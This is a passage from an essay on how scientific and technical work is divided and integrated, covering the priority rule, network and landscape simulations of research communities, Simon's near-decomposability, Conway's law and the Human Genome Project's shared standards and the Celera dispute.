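Strevens (2003), in *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science*, argues that giving credit only to the first discoverer is a sensible way to allocate scientists. Once someone has found the structure of a molecule, finding it again brings society little extra benefit. Rewarding second place would encourage people to pursue a discovery that somebody else was probably going to make first. When only the first success counts, a scientist has to weigh a programme's chance of success against the number of rivals already in it, and some will choose a less promising programme where they are more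 likely to make a difference. Strevens (2013), in *Herding and the quest for credit*, considers several ways in which too many researchers could still end up in one programme.

Scientists who come second in a race to publish still get most of the credit, at least as measured by citations. Hill and Stein analysed more than 1,600 races to determine the structures of proteins. Papers that came second received 21 percent fewer citations over five years than those that came first, according to Kellogg Insight (2025), a magazine from Northwestern University's business school. Scientists therefore have less reason to avoid a crowded race than they would under a strict winner-takes-all rule.

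*Novelty versus Replicability* objects that Strevens's defence of the priority rule also depends on strong assumptions about whether findings replicate. If a first result has a good chance of being wrong, a second team that gets the same answer has done something valuable, but the rule gives that team little or no credit. The rule may even make first results worse. In a simulation by Tiokhin, Yan and Morgan, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also covers, competition for priority pushed scientists towards smaller samples and less reliable findings.

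Kitcher and Strevens explain how a community can spread its effort over rival approaches in case some fail. In their examples, one success is enough, and nobody has to combine the X-ray photographs with the models. Spreading people over approaches is much easier than integrating their results, so we learn little from a community's success at it about how the pieces of a large result come to fit together.

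### Can scientists know too much about each other's results?

Polanyi compared scientists to helpers assembling a jigsaw puzzle, and he wanted all of them to see the whole puzzle. Zollman (2007), in *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities*, found conditions in which a group of scientists does better when its members can't see all of one another's results.

He begins with four medical researchers who disagree about a new treatment. They put the probability that it is better than the old one at 0.33, 0.49, 0.51 and 0.66. The two optimists test it, while the others keep using the old treatment, which provides no evidence about the new one. The new treatment is better, but both tests come out slightly against it. Each result would have probability 0.4 if the new treatment were better and 0.6 if it were worse, so each multiplies the odds that it is better by two thirds.

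The most optimistic researcher starts with odds of 0.66 to 0.34, or about 1.94. After one bad result the odds fall to 1.29, a probability of 0.56, and after two they fall to 0.86, a probability of 0.46. If she knows only her own bad result, she tries again and may discover the mistake. If she also hears about her colleague's bad result, she gives up. Then nobody is testing the treatment, so no new evidence can correct the mistake. Two misleading results in a row have a 0.4 × 0.4, or 16 percent, chance of occurring, so this isn't unusual.

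Zollman then ran thousands of simulations with groups of different sizes. In some groups everyone saw everyone's results, and in others the researchers were arranged in a ring and saw only the results of their two neighbours. The rings reached the truth more often but took much longer. He tried every possible network for groups of up to six and found the same pattern. In a sparse network, a run of unlucky results reached few researchers, so someone kept testing the better option, but good results also spread slowly.

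It is unclear how often real scientists face this situation. In Zollman's simulations, the old option succeeded 50 percent of the time and the better one 50.1 percent. With a gap that small, the expected advantage takes about 250,000 trials to equal one standard deviation of chance variation. *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) repeated the simulations with success rates of up to 70 percent, groups of up to 100 and much larger batches of data. Limiting communication helped only when there were few researchers, little data in each round and hardly any difference between the options; otherwise it just slowed everyone down.

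Even in hard cases, a community can keep some of its members working on an unpopular option without hiding results. When Frey and Šešelja made simulated scientists somewhat reluctant to abandon their current theory, fully connected groups did better than sparse ones. Kummerfeld and Zollman got a similar result by letting scientists occasionally learn about the option they weren't pursuing. But when they let each scientist decide how much to explore, the scientists left it to one another and the group explored too little. Zollman (2025) now says the research broadly shows no simple relationship between network structure and belief. Rosenstock and colleagues' results are a good reason not to advise scientists to talk less.

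### Searching a landscape of ideas

Choosing between two treatments is a simpler problem than most in science. *Epistemic Landscapes and the Division of Cognitive Labor* (Weisberg and Muldoon, 2009) models scientists exploring a whole research topic, such as how young children understand pretend play. Each point on a map represents an approach to the topic, which is a combination of question, instruments, analysis and background theory. The height at that point represents the significance of what a scientist would learn by using the approach. The map has two hills, and the scientists start at random places on the flat ground.

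The simplest scientists, called controls, ignore everyone else. They take a step and keep going if the ground has risen. If it has fallen, they step back and turn in a random direction. On level ground they have a 2 percent chance of trying a new direction and otherwise stay put. Followers look nearby for better approaches that somebody has already used, while mavericks prefer approaches that nobody has tried.

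Groups of only followers did worse than the controls. Groups of only mavericks did far better than both, and adding a few mavericks to a group of followers made the followers more productive. Weisberg and Muldoon therefore suggest that a mix of cautious and adventurous scientists is ideal in many fields, perhaps because being a maverick requires more resources.

Later modellers disputed much of this. Followers in the original model can copy a colleague's approach exactly, which is a strange way to do research. Alexander, Himmelreich and Thompson (2015) reported errors behind the original conclusions and introduced scientists who "swarm", choosing approaches close to their colleagues' but not identical to them. They found that seeking novelty is not always the best strategy. Johanna Thoma (2015) compared explorers, who look for something very different from existing work, with extractors,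 who look for something similar but new. In her model, a mixture of the two helped as long as scientists were flexible enough about changing projects and knew enough about other people's work.

The details are unsettled, but the agents in all these simulations are extremely simple. A control can't understand what pretend play is or converse with another control, yet it moves uphill within a few hundred steps. This is some evidence that a group can spread out and search even if its members aren't very intelligent.

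The modeller, though, has already done much of the scientists' work. Zollman's researchers already know what the two treatments are and how likely each result would be if the new one were better. Weisberg and Muldoon's scientists start with a finished map of possible approaches and learn how significant each one is as soon as they try it. Kitcher's chemists can tell at once whether an answer is correct. In a real field, people have to invent the approaches, argue about which questions matter and decide whether an experiment worked. The simulations don't show whether agents this simple could do any of that.

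Such models may not explain real science. Šešelja, who also builds them, argues that newly proposed, highly idealized simulations typically represent only logical possibilities. Learning more from them requires connecting them with how scientists behave.

### Could sealed-off specialists decide what to believe?

The models leave out what is perhaps the hardest task, recognizing that one piece of knowledge is relevant to another. The philosopher Jerry Fodor based an argument about the mind on this problem in *The Modularity of Mind* (1983).

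Fodor thought that parts of the mind, such as those that handle vision, are modules, which are sealed off from most of what the person knows. In one illusion, two lines of equal length look unequal because of the arrowheads at their ends. They still look unequal after you have measured them, because your visual system doesn't use the measurement.

Fodor thought that deciding what to believe was a different kind of process, and he used science to explain why. Evidence for a scientific theory can come from anywhere. A fact about plants could turn out to matter to a theory about stars if someone found a connection. Scientists also judge a theory partly by how well it fits their other beliefs and how simple it keeps the whole set. Fodor thought that individuals form beliefs in much the same way. A sealed module can't draw on whatever information is relevant, so he concluded that modules can't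 form beliefs this way.

Steven Pinker replied in *So How Does the Mind Work?* (2005) that the comparison is misleading, because scientific conclusions come from thousands of people working over long periods, whereas one person makes up their mind about everyday things in moments. Thagard's *Societies of Minds* (1993) had already proposed treating science as distributed computing, in which many processors share a job. If the community confirms conclusions collectively, no individual has to consider everything.

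One of Polanyi's stories supports Fodor. In 1947 the distinguished physicist Lord Rayleigh published simple experiments that seemed to show hydrogen atoms giving up astonishing amounts of energy when they hit a metal wire. The physicists Polanyi asked couldn't find anything wrong with the experiments, but none of them believed the result or thought it worth repeating, and Polanyi thinks they missed nothing by ignoring it. They seem to have judged it against their whole picture of how atoms behave. Someone who knew only the rules for checking an experiment probably couldn't have done the same.

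Pinker's reply still succeeds against part of Fodor's argument. Scientists as a group don't consult everything relevant either, as Hermann's experience shows. They rely on connections that somebody happens to make, often after years of delay, so their success doesn't prove that any mind can survey all its knowledge at once.

But the reply doesn't show that sealed specialists would be enough, because the people in Polanyi's chains aren't sealed. Somebody had to see that a calculation about forces inside the Earth was a problem for Wegener's theory. Once people know about such a connection, they can write a rule that sends the next calculation to the right department, but the first time there is no rule. Replacing this kind of insight with a comparison of every result with every other would mean checking about 500 billion pairs for a million papers, and whoever compared two papers would have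 to understand both.

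## When can work be divided so that nobody doing a part needs to understand the whole?

Nobody could compare every scientific result with every other, but nearly all of those comparisons would be pointless anyway. A new measurement of the Moon's orbit has no bearing on how bees find flowers. Herbert Simon thought that in complex systems generally, any one thing has strong connections with very few others, which he called the "empty world hypothesis" in *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962). If he was right, someone who knows where the strong connections are can divide the work so that each connection falls within a single part. The people doing one part can then mostly ignore the others.

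### Two watchmakers

Simon illustrates the benefit with a parable about two watchmakers, Tempus and Hora, whose customers keep telephoning. Each watch has about 1,000 parts. When Tempus puts down an unfinished watch to answer the phone, it falls to pieces and he has to start again. Hora makes groups of ten parts that hold together when he puts them down, joins ten of these into a larger group, and joins ten larger groups into a watch. He has to complete 100 + 10 + 1 = 111 small assemblies for each watch, but a phone call ruins only the one he is working on.

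Suppose the chance of a call is p each time either man adds a piece. To get k pieces together, he first has to get k − 1 together and then add one more, and on average he must go through all of that 1/(1 − p) times. The expected number of steps works out as

S(k) = [(1/(1 − p))ᵏ − 1] / p

If p, the chance of an interruption at each step, is 1 percent, Tempus needs about 2.3 million steps to finish a watch. Hora needs about 10.6 steps for each small assembly, or 1,174 for the whole watch, so he is nearly 2,000 times as fast. Simon calculated 4,000 times. Saltzer (1996), in *Suggestions for classroom discussion*, notes for a computing course at MIT, explains that Simon compared the work lost per interruption when he needed the work lost per assembly.

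Hora's advantage depends on how often the phone rings. If it never rang, Tempus would be slightly faster, needing 1,000 steps to Hora's 1,110, because Hora also has to join his groups together. With one call in every thousand steps, Tempus would need about 1,720 steps and Hora 1,116. Dividing a job into stable parts saves a great deal of work when something is almost certain to go wrong before anyone could finish the whole, and otherwise saves only a little.

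It also helps if people can tell that a part is right before the whole is finished. Simon imagines a safe with ten dials, each with 100 settings. Someone trying combinations blindly would need about fifty billion billion attempts on average. If a fault makes each dial click at its correct setting, the average falls to about 500. Ten burglars could then take one dial each and know nothing about the other nine. Without the clicks, sharing out the dials would be useless, because no burglar could tell when their dial was right.

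### Strong links inside, weak links between

Few real jobs divide as cleanly as opening the faulty safe. Simon was more interested in nearly decomposable systems, whose parts are weakly linked, such as the chemical company in Drexler's example.

Simon pictures a building with perfectly insulated outer walls. Thick walls separate the rooms, and thin partitions divide each room into cubicles. Here is a small invented version, with cubicles A1 and A2 in one room and B1 and B2 in the other. Each number is the rate at which heat passes between two cubicles, in degrees per hour for each degree of temperature difference.

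| | A1 | A2 | B1 | B2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | – | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| A2 | 1 | – | 0.02 | 0 |
| B1 | 0 | 0.02 | – | 1 |
| B2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | – |

The large numbers form a block for each room, and the only link between the blocks is the wall that A2 shares with B1. Suppose the four cubicles start at 30, 18, 12 and 20 degrees. Three hours later, both cubicles in room A are close to 24 degrees and both in room B are close to 16, and the other room has had little effect on either pair. The two rooms take days to even out, and after five days they are at about 20.4 and 19.6 degrees.

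Simon concludes that each part of a nearly decomposable system behaves almost independently of the others over short periods, and over long periods depends on the others only through their aggregate behavior. Once the temperatures of the cubicles in each room have evened out, someone predicting the building's temperature needs only one thermometer per room. Similarly, a team designing an aircraft's wing may need the fuselage's total weight but not a list of its rivets.

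Dividing work this way fails if a detail in one part has a large effect on another. If a thermostat in cubicle B2 controlled a heater in A1, the thick wall would hardly matter. Paul Cilliers, who introduced a reprint of Simon's paper, thinks Simon was a little optimistic in hoping that connections between parts matter less. Their effects are nonlinear, so a small cause may have a disproportionately large effect, and nobody can predict them in any general way. Some things also don't belong to any one part. *Complex systems* (2011) gives the example of a business lobby group, which may influence both a government's policies and a healthcare system's strategy. Simon himself had to make an exception for consumers, who are strongly linked to most of the industries in an economy.

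### Hiding decisions

Only some ways of dividing work let people do one part without knowing what happens in the others. Parnas (1972), in *On the Criteria To Be Used in Decomposing Systems into Modules*, points out that the benefit of dividing a computer program into modules, or separate parts, depends on how one chooses the parts.

Dividing work by its steps, the obvious choice, can leave every worker needing to know the same detail. Suppose three programmers each write one step of a program that reads a library's loan records, sorts them by date and prints reminders. All three would have to know how the records store a date, and if the library changed the format, all three would have to rewrite their code.

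Parnas advises programmers to start by listing the decisions that are difficult or likely to change, and to design each module so that it hides one of these decisions from the other modules, a principle called information hiding. In the library program, one person would write a module that stores the dates and can report which of two loans is older. The other programmers could use its answers without learning the date format.

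People can safely ignore a module's internal details only if they agree on what is visible from outside. Carliss Baldwin and Kim Clark call such agreements design rules. These rules cover the architecture, the interfaces between the parts and the tests that each part must pass (Colfer and Baldwin, 2016, *The mirroring hypothesis*). After IBM introduced System/360, the first modular computer system, specialist firms could enter the industry by making single components.

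With the right rule, people sometimes need to know almost nothing about each other's work. Saltzer's notes discuss how hundreds of millions of computers on the internet get different names without anyone needing to see the whole list. A central body assigns the ending that universities share. Whoever manages that ending gives each university its own name under it, and the university does the same for its laboratories. Someone in one laboratory can then call a computer "ginger" without checking whether anyone else has, because the full name includes the laboratory's and university's names.

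This is good evidence that organization alone can integrate some work. But the requirement is unusually simple, since the names only have to be different, not work together as the parts of an engine do.

### Do products copy the organizations that make them?

The way an organization divides its people can also determine how it divides its product, whether or not that division is a good one. Conway (1968), in *How Do Committees Invent?*, argues that this is almost unavoidable. Every part of a system has a group that designed it, and if two parts work together, their designers must have agreed on an interface. So a diagram of the parts and their connections should match a diagram of the design groups and their connections, except that one group may have designed several parts.

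Conway describes a research organization that had eight people to write two compilers, programs that translate a programming language into instructions a computer can run. It assigned five people to one compiler and three to the other. The first compiler ran in five phases and the second in three.

Conway argued that a product's structure matches that of the organization that designs it, but he admitted in a note that the argument may be trivial, depending on what counts as negotiating an interface. He later recalled that the *Harvard Business Review* rejected the paper because he hadn't proved his thesis. The computing magazine *Datamation* published it instead, and the software engineer Fred Brooks named the idea Conway's law. Researchers now usually call this match mirroring.

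Conway's law suggests that people who rarely meet will produce parts with fewer connections between them. MacCormack, Baldwin and Rusnak (2012) tested this in *Exploring the duality between product and organizational architectures* by comparing pairs of programs that did similar jobs. One program in each pair came from a large, scattered community of volunteers and the other from a close-knit team, usually inside a company.

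MacCormack and colleagues recorded every case in which one file of a program uses another, and then followed the chains. Suppose file A uses B and C, B uses D, C uses E, and E uses F. A change to F could cause trouble in E, C and A, although A never uses F directly. If each file also counts as affected by a change to itself, 15 of the 36 possible pairings of a changed file with an affected file occur. On average, a change to one file could therefore affect 42 percent of the files. They call this percentage the propagation cost.

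| Type of program | Scattered volunteers | Close-knit team |
|---|---|---|
| Personal finance | 7.7% | 47.1% |
| Word processor | 8.3% | 41.8% |
| Spreadsheet | 23.6% | 54.3% |
| Operating system (Linux and Solaris) | 7.2% | 22.6% |
| Operating system (Linux and XNU) | 7.2% | 24.8% |
| Database | 11.3% | 43.2% |

The volunteers' program had the lower propagation cost in every comparison, by a factor of between two and six. (The paper gives a factor of eight, but its own figures don't support that.) Among the volunteers' programs, the spreadsheet had the highest propagation cost. One person had made almost 40 percent of the changes to it, and four people about 70 percent, so it was closer to a small team's product than the others were. Spreadsheets may also be harder to divide, since the close-knit team's version had the highest propagation cost of all.

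These results don't show that poor communication causes modular design. Volunteers who never meet may create fewer connections between parts, but the people who start such projects may also keep the parts separate on purpose, so that newcomers can contribute without learning everything. Volunteers may also prefer to join projects that are already easy to understand. The researchers compared only five types of program, and they matched the pairs by size without testing whether the programs in each pair did exactly the same things. Still, the differences are large, and they suggest that a program's job doesn't fully determine how its parts depend on one another.

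Colfer and Baldwin collected 142 studies of mirroring in many industries. Fifty of them looked for it within and between firms. Of these, 70 percent found clear mirroring, 22 percent found partial mirroring and 8 percent found none. Of 18 similar studies of open collaborative projects, mostly in software, 56 percent found no mirroring. Many of those described volunteers who worked together in short bursts, or core programmers who worked throughout the program.

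Volunteers can do this partly because they can see the program, as Polanyi's helpers could see the puzzle. A volunteer inspects its current state, makes a change and checks whether it still works, and others can undo the change if it doesn't. Colfer and Baldwin call this stigmergy, a term also used for how social insects coordinate. They think it works only when people can choose what to do without information from one another, and the evidence for it comes mainly from small contributions. A small core group usually looks after the larger components and the system as a whole, and its members talk to each other often.

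### When the connections change

An organization whose structure closely matches its product may have trouble when someone invents a different arrangement of the same components. Rebecca Henderson and Kim Clark studied makers of photolithographic equipment, which prints circuit patterns onto silicon chips. As MacCormack and colleagues describe, a different firm took the lead with each new generation of equipment. The established firms had plenty of experience with the components but failed to respond to changes in how these fitted together.

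Their knowledge of the old connections between parts was built into how they were organized. For example, a lens group and a group that designs the moving platform under the lens might routinely send each other a fixed list of measurements. If a new design makes the lens sensitive to the platform's vibration, and vibration isn't on the list, both groups can do their usual work perfectly and still produce a bad machine. Colfer and Baldwin call this the mirroring trap. They cite a later study in which two aircraft fleets were grounded because people relied on working relationships from an earlier design.

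Some firms avoid the trap by keeping knowledge that their own tasks don't require. Stefano Brusoni, Andrea Prencipe and Keith Pavitt found that aircraft-engine makers "know more than they make". These firms buy many components from specialists, but they need to understand a wide range of technologies to coordinate the suppliers and make the components work together. In *Managing Knowledge in Loosely Coupled Networks*, Brusoni and Prencipe (2001) criticize the common assumption that deciding what to make also settles what a firm needs to know.

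Colfer and Baldwin's review partly supports them. In 20 studies of firms, the organization only partly mirrored the product, typically because the firm knew about more than its own tasks, and all of those organizations performed well. Organizations that strictly mirrored the product performed well in 21 studies and badly in six. The perfect record of partial mirroring probably overstates its success, because management researchers like to study successful firms and may never have looked at those where it failed.

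Even written specifications may require more shared knowledge than their writers expect. When Chrysler first ordered windscreen wipers for the Jeep Cherokee from an outside supplier, it gave the supplier explicit specifications and expected it to design the wipers separately. The supplier misunderstood some of them, the design failed and the two firms had to start again. They held regular meetings and daily phone calls during the second attempt, which succeeded. The engineers who wrote the original specifications presumably knew things about the car that they hadn't thought to write down.

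Colfer and Baldwin also explain why new work needs more conversation than familiar work. Engineers can write a rule for how two parts affect each other once they understand it, but until then they have to keep exchanging information. Research projects usually involve a good deal of new work, so scientists probably can't work apart as much as people in firms that make established products.

### Who finds the places to cut?

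Hora both designed and assembled his watches. He could have hired 111 assistants who each knew how to join ten pieces, but someone would first have had to work out which ten pieces would hold together. Saltzer warns in his notes that the right division may be very hard to find among thousands of equally plausible wrong ones.

Simon explains how nearly decomposable systems can arise without a designer. If complex things form from simpler ones by chance, those with stable intermediate stages have time to form and the others mostly don't. He thinks nearly decomposable systems are common in nature for this reason, though he concedes that they are a vanishingly small share of all imaginable systems. He leaves open how far the world really has this structure and how far we fail to notice the parts of it that don't. Saltzer's notes suggest the weather as an example of the latter, since meteorologists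 divide it into levels to make the calculations possible, even though it isn't really organized that way.

People designing something new can't wait for most of the failures to disappear, but unlike a meteorologist, they have some freedom to choose how the parts depend on each other. When outside programmers rejected the code of Netscape's Mozilla browser as too complex, a team at Netscape reorganized it into a more modular program with the same functions. Many of the connections in the old design were therefore unnecessary.

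Dividing work can fail when an organization doesn't yet understand how the parts affect one another. In the 1990s and early 2000s, several carmakers tried to hand the design and testing of whole sections of a car to their suppliers. Ford moved quickly and failed, because the sections affected one another in ways its engineers hadn't yet worked out. Hyundai moved more slowly and seemed to be succeeding by the time of Colfer and Baldwin's review. The review includes ten studies of organizations that did badly after dividing a product before they understood these effects well enough.

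Near-decomposability depends partly on the problem and partly on how designers solve it. Designers can remove some connections but not others, and they have to study how the parts affect one another to find out which. In Baldwin and Clark's account, designers first trace the dependencies and their causes, and only then write rules that let people stop thinking about them. Modular work is efficient because people can do their parts without understanding the whole, but this requires someone to have understood much of the whole beforehand, though several people may have built up that understanding over many years.

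Conway thought organizations often go wrong when they divide the work. A manager can't assign teams without some preliminary idea of the system's parts, and once the teams exist, they make some designs practically impossible. The first idea is almost never the best, so the teams may have to change too. But designers under pressure tend to hand out tasks just when the system is becoming too complicated for them to understand. Ten people can form 45 pairs and a hundred people can form 4,950, so a large organization soon has to restrict who talks to whom. By then its departments may be based on the designer's confused idea of the system, and a specialist who sees only one department's work is unlikely to notice that the boundary is in the wrong place.

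## What did common standards do for the genome projects, and what was left to people?

Work on DNA is easier to divide than work on a car, because a laboratory can read one stretch of DNA without knowing what comes next. DNA is a string of four kinds of chemical unit, called bases, which biologists write as A, C, G and T. The human genome, one full set of these strings, has about three billion bases. The Human Genome Project, a publicly funded effort that ran from 1990 to 2003, divided them among laboratories in the United States, Britain, Germany, France, Japan and China.

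Sequencing machines typically read about 500 bases at a time, far less than a whole chromosome, so someone had to put millions of short readings in order. *Beyond the Human Genome Project* compares this to a jigsaw puzzle in which two pieces fit if the end of one reading matches the beginning of the next. But many sequences recur throughout the genome in nearly the same form, so two readings can match perfectly and still come from different chromosomes.

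### From chromosome to finished sequence

Three of the project's leaders, Waterston, Lander and Sulston, describe its method in *On the sequencing of the human genome* (2002). Laboratories cut many copies of the genome into overlapping fragments of about 170,000 bases and grew copies of each fragment in bacteria. They used known landmarks in the DNA to work out where the fragments came from, and chose a set that covered the genome. Each sequencing centre was responsible for some of these fragments. It broke them at random into small pieces, read the pieces, and used a computer to join overlapping readings. Its staff then looked for gaps and doubtful places and did further experiments to fix them, a stage called finishing. Finally, the project merged neighbouring fragments.

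Mapping the large fragments first limited most of the confusion caused by repeated sequences to within single fragments. If the same repeat occurs on chromosomes 3 and 11, a computer assembling one fragment of chromosome 3 has no data from the copy on chromosome 11. The map therefore made the parts nearly independent, so a centre could do its share without knowing much about the others' work.

Breaking DNA at random means that some bases get read many times and others not at all. Coverage, written c, is the total number of bases read divided by the length of the genome. With N readings of length L from a genome of length G, c is NL/G. Each reading misses a particular base with probability 1 − L/G, so the probability that all of them miss it is

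(1 − L/G)ᴺ ≈ e⁻ᶜ

For a genome of three billion bases, this gives:

| Coverage | Share of bases missed | Number of bases missed |
|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 13.5% | 406 million |
| 5-fold | 0.67% | 20 million |
| 8-fold | 0.034% | 1 million |
| 10-fold | 0.0045% | 136,000 |

Eightfold coverage takes 48 million readings of 500 bases. The million missing bases would lie in about 16,000 gaps, averaging around 60 bases each. Reading more DNA at random is a wasteful way to close them, since most of the new readings would cover bases the centre already had.

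A planner can use this formula to decide how much sequencing to buy without knowing any biology. But it assumes that the readings are spread evenly across the genome and that the computer detects every overlap. In practice, bacteria copy some stretches of DNA badly, the sequencing chemistry fails on others, and repeated sequences produce false overlaps. Finishing staff had to deal with the places where the assumptions failed.

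### Two agreements made in Bermuda

In February 1996, some 50 scientists and administrators met in Bermuda to plan the sequencing, according to *A Brief (If Insular) History of the Human Genome Project*. They agreed to release their data on the internet immediately and not to seek patents on it. The project's policy was to put new sequence online every day. Biologists were used to releasing data when they published a paper, and an earlier American rule had given them six months.

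*The Bermuda Triangle* (Maxson Jones, Ankeny and Cook-Deegan, 2018) traces the daily release of sequence data to biologists studying a small worm, *C. elegans*, who had long shared unfinished results to check quality and coordinate their work. The same reasons applied to the human genome. Neighbouring fragments overlap, so if two centres published different versions of the shared stretch, anyone could see that at least one had made a mistake.

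The rule spread through funders' pressure as well as its usefulness. Maxson Jones and colleagues stress that the US National Institutes of Health and the Wellcome Trust, a British charity, together paid for 90 percent of the human sequencing and could insist on the rule. Germany, Japan and France had conflicting policies on publicly funded data and had to make exceptions to them.

The other agreement concerned accuracy. Software gave each base a quality score based on P, the estimated probability that the base was wrong:

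Q = −10 log₁₀(P)

A score of 20 means one chance in 100 of an error, 30 means one in 1,000 and 40 means one in 10,000. If the errors in two readings are independent, their scores can be added. For example, if each reading has a score of 20, the chance that both are wrong about the same base is 1/100 × 1/100, which corresponds to a score of 40. In 1997 the project's principal investigators set a target for finished sequence of less than one error in 10,000 bases, with no gaps.

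The common standards were a very good interface between centres, because a centre in Texas could use a sequence from Japan without knowing which machine had produced it or who had been on duty.

To check whether centres met the target, Schmutz, Wheeler and colleagues resequenced 197 fragments that seven centres had finished in 2001 and 2002. *Quality assessment of the human genome sequence* (2004) reports that they found on average one wrong base in about 54,000, and that all seven centres met the standard. But the centres' error rates ranged from one in 25,000 to one in 154,000, and quality was most strongly associated with which centre had done the work. Centres had different ideas of when a region was finished. Schmutz and colleagues put this down partly to staff experience and to how closely each group kept in touch with the rest of the project.

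The quality score also left out the most serious mistakes. It applies to one base at a time, so a sequence could have excellent scores throughout and still have two sections joined in the wrong place. Schmutz and colleagues found 13 errors that each made at least 50 bases in a row wrong, many of them bad joins or deletions in repetitive DNA. Of the 13 fragments that missed the accuracy target, 12 did so because of such an error. Most of these errors looked suspicious in the centre's own data, so an attentive person could often have caught them.

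Nine contributors produced about 94 percent of the sequence, although clear standards might in principle have let hundreds of small laboratories take part. In Schmutz and colleagues' check, the three largest centres in the first round made fewer than half as many errors per base as the four smaller ones in the second. The rounds covered different periods and different stretches of DNA, so size may not explain the difference, but the written standard clearly didn't make the centres interchangeable.

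### The dispute with Celera

The standards specified what a finished sequence should be like, but not how to produce it. In 1996 and 1997 geneticists argued over whether to map large fragments at all. The alternative, called whole-genome shotgun sequencing, was to break up the entire genome, read the pieces and have a computer assemble everything at once. The public project's leaders rejected it because they thought the risk of false joins was too great, and mapping and preparing the fragments took less than a tenth of the budget anyway.

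Celera Genomics was formed in 1998 to try the rejected method. Its head, Craig Venter, predicted that tenfold coverage would leave fewer than 5,000 pieces, which is close to what the coverage formula suggests. The geneticist Maynard Olson expected more than 100,000. Celera's paper, *The sequence of the human genome* (2001), didn't settle the disagreement, because the company had collected only 27 million readings, or 5.1-fold coverage. At that coverage, even the formula predicts about 165,000 gaps.

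Celera made up some of the difference with the public project's data, which it could download because of the Bermuda rules. It cut the public sequence into artificial readings of 550 bases and fed them to its assembly program along with its own readings.

Waterston and colleagues objected that these artificial readings were too easy to reassemble because each overlapped the next by exactly half, whereas real readings fall at random and leave gaps. They tested this on the finished sequence of chromosome 22. With perfectly spaced readings at twofold coverage, half of the reassembled sequence lay in unbroken stretches of at least 421,000 bases. With random readings at the same coverage, that length fell to under 2,000 bases, and even fivefold coverage raised it to only 11,000. They concluded that Celera had in effect kept the public project's assembly, and that its paper did not really test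 its method or provide an independent sequence.

Celera's scientists replied that chromosome 22 is only about 1 percent of the genome, and that most of the public data were rough drafts full of errors. When Myers, Sutton and colleagues repeated the test in *On the sequencing and assembly of the human genome*, including the rest of the genome and allowing for imperfect matches, the figure for chromosome 22 fell to about 20,000 bases. They said the long-range order in their sequence came from Celera's own paired readings, which were taken from the two ends of DNA pieces of known length and so could be placed roughly the right distance apart.

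This reply seriously weakens the claim that the public assembly survived being cut up. Even so, Celera's sequence was not independent, and Myers and colleagues accept that neither of their two assemblies used the method in a completely pure form. Celera based all its biological analysis on the second, for which it sorted readings by the public project's mapped fragments before assembling them. *Whole-genome shotgun assembly and comparison of human genome assemblies* (2004) is better evidence for the method, because it concerns an assembly that Celera made from its own readings alone.

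The release rules let a hostile competitor combine the two data sets without a meeting. But working out what the combined result proved took people who understood the map, the chemistry and the assembly software, and even they disagreed.

### Four weeks in 2000

The public project nearly failed to assemble its own draft. In 1999 Eric Lander asked David Haussler, a computer scientist at the University of California, Santa Cruz, to help find genes in the sequence. Haussler recalls in an interview with the geneticist Jane Gitschier (2013, in *Life, the Universe, and Everything*) that his group then had nothing to analyse. The sequence was still in small pieces, and the project's two assembly efforts weren't succeeding.

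Assembly wasn't the group's job, and the group had no money for it. A postdoctoral researcher there had designed an elegant program, but it couldn't handle enough data. Jim Kent, a graduate student who had written computer games and knew both biology and mathematics, decided to try. By Haussler's account, Kent wrote thousands of lines of code in about four weeks, icing his wrists because he was typing so much. He delivered an assembly on 22 June 2000, four days before the White House announced the draft.

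Kent and Haussler's *Assembly of the Working Draft of the Human Genome with GigAssembler* describes data containing roughly 400,000 initial stretches of sequence in about 30,000 large fragments. Kent's program merged overlapping stretches and then used other evidence to put them in order. Some of this evidence came from the RNA copies that cells make of genes. If the beginning of one RNA copy matches stretch A and the end matches stretch B, then A and B probably belong near each other, in that order. Haussler counted 13 kinds of input, many of which contradicted one another, and the program had to choose which to rely on.

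Haussler says that a committee could have argued about this for years, that a team of programmers who each solved part of it would also have needed years, and that only one person with everything in his head could have done it in time. Ngo had this kind of job in mind when he said that some tasks are hard to divide. But Haussler was Kent's colleague and co-author, and he was looking back more than a decade later. He also mentions that Celera's team finished its own assembly on 24 June. Celera had different data and had planned for assembly from the start, but its success suggests that a team could write such a program if given the job early enough.

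Kent also relied on the work of thousands of people who had followed the rules. The fragments had known positions and the data were public, so a student outside the official assembly effort could use them. The project needed someone to understand how all the evidence fitted together, but once Kent had written the program, others mostly didn't need to repeat his reasoning. *Working Drafts Produced by GigAssembler* lists seven versions of the draft, made as better data came in. The first covered an estimated 70 percent of the genome and the last, less than a year later, 92 percent.

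### Complete genomes and many genomes

The project's "no gaps" standard allowed a centre to call a sequence gapless despite a break in certain difficult places, provided it marked the break in the database. Every centre could therefore meet the standard while long repetitive regions remained unread. Most of these were regions where nobody's method worked.

The Telomere-to-Telomere consortium, named after the ends of chromosomes, filled in the gaps nearly two decades later. The sequence it published in 2022 added about 8 percent of the genome. New machines could read many thousands of bases at a time, enough to cross a repeat and reach recognizable DNA on both sides. The consortium also chose cells whose two copies of each chromosome are almost identical, so it didn't have to separate the mother's version from the father's. More coverage with the old machines couldn't have filled these gaps,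 regardless of what the formula predicted.

One complete genome still represents one person's DNA, so the Human Pangenome Reference Consortium is building a reference from many people. Its second release came out in May 2025, according to *Rare disease genomics in an era of human pangenomics*. *HPRC2* (Lucas, Hebbar and colleagues, 2026) describes the release, which contains 230 genomes, or 460 sets of chromosomes, since everyone inherits two. Members from about 90 institutions divided the work. Some chose the people to include, and others sequenced, assembled, checked or aligned the genomes, or marked the genes.

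A program chose most of the additional people from an existing collection. At each step it picked the person who would add the largest number of common variants not yet in the set. Lucas and colleagues tested the result against about 440,000 participants in an American health study, who together carried roughly 7.27 million common small variants. The first release had missed 588,000 of these, and the second missed 41,000.

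The program could do this because people had already decided what it should maximize. The consortium wanted to choose people by measured genetic variation instead of racial or national categories, and it had a group working alongside the geneticists on ethical, legal and social questions, including what to call the samples. Each sample keeps its original label, such as "Yoruba in Ibadan, Nigeria", and the researchers use broader groupings only where an analysis needs them.

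Shared formats also let other projects use these genomes. *COSIGT*, a 2026 method for identifying gene variants, combined assemblies from two consortia. One set already followed a common naming scheme for people and chromosomes, and the team renamed the other to match. *An Icelandic pangenome reference* drew partly on the consortium's assemblies. Its researchers had also assembled hundreds of Icelandic genomes, and the formats allowed them to add the large structural variants from these. They decided to leave those variants out of the reference's main framework because they judged the consortium's assemblies to be better.

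### Curators

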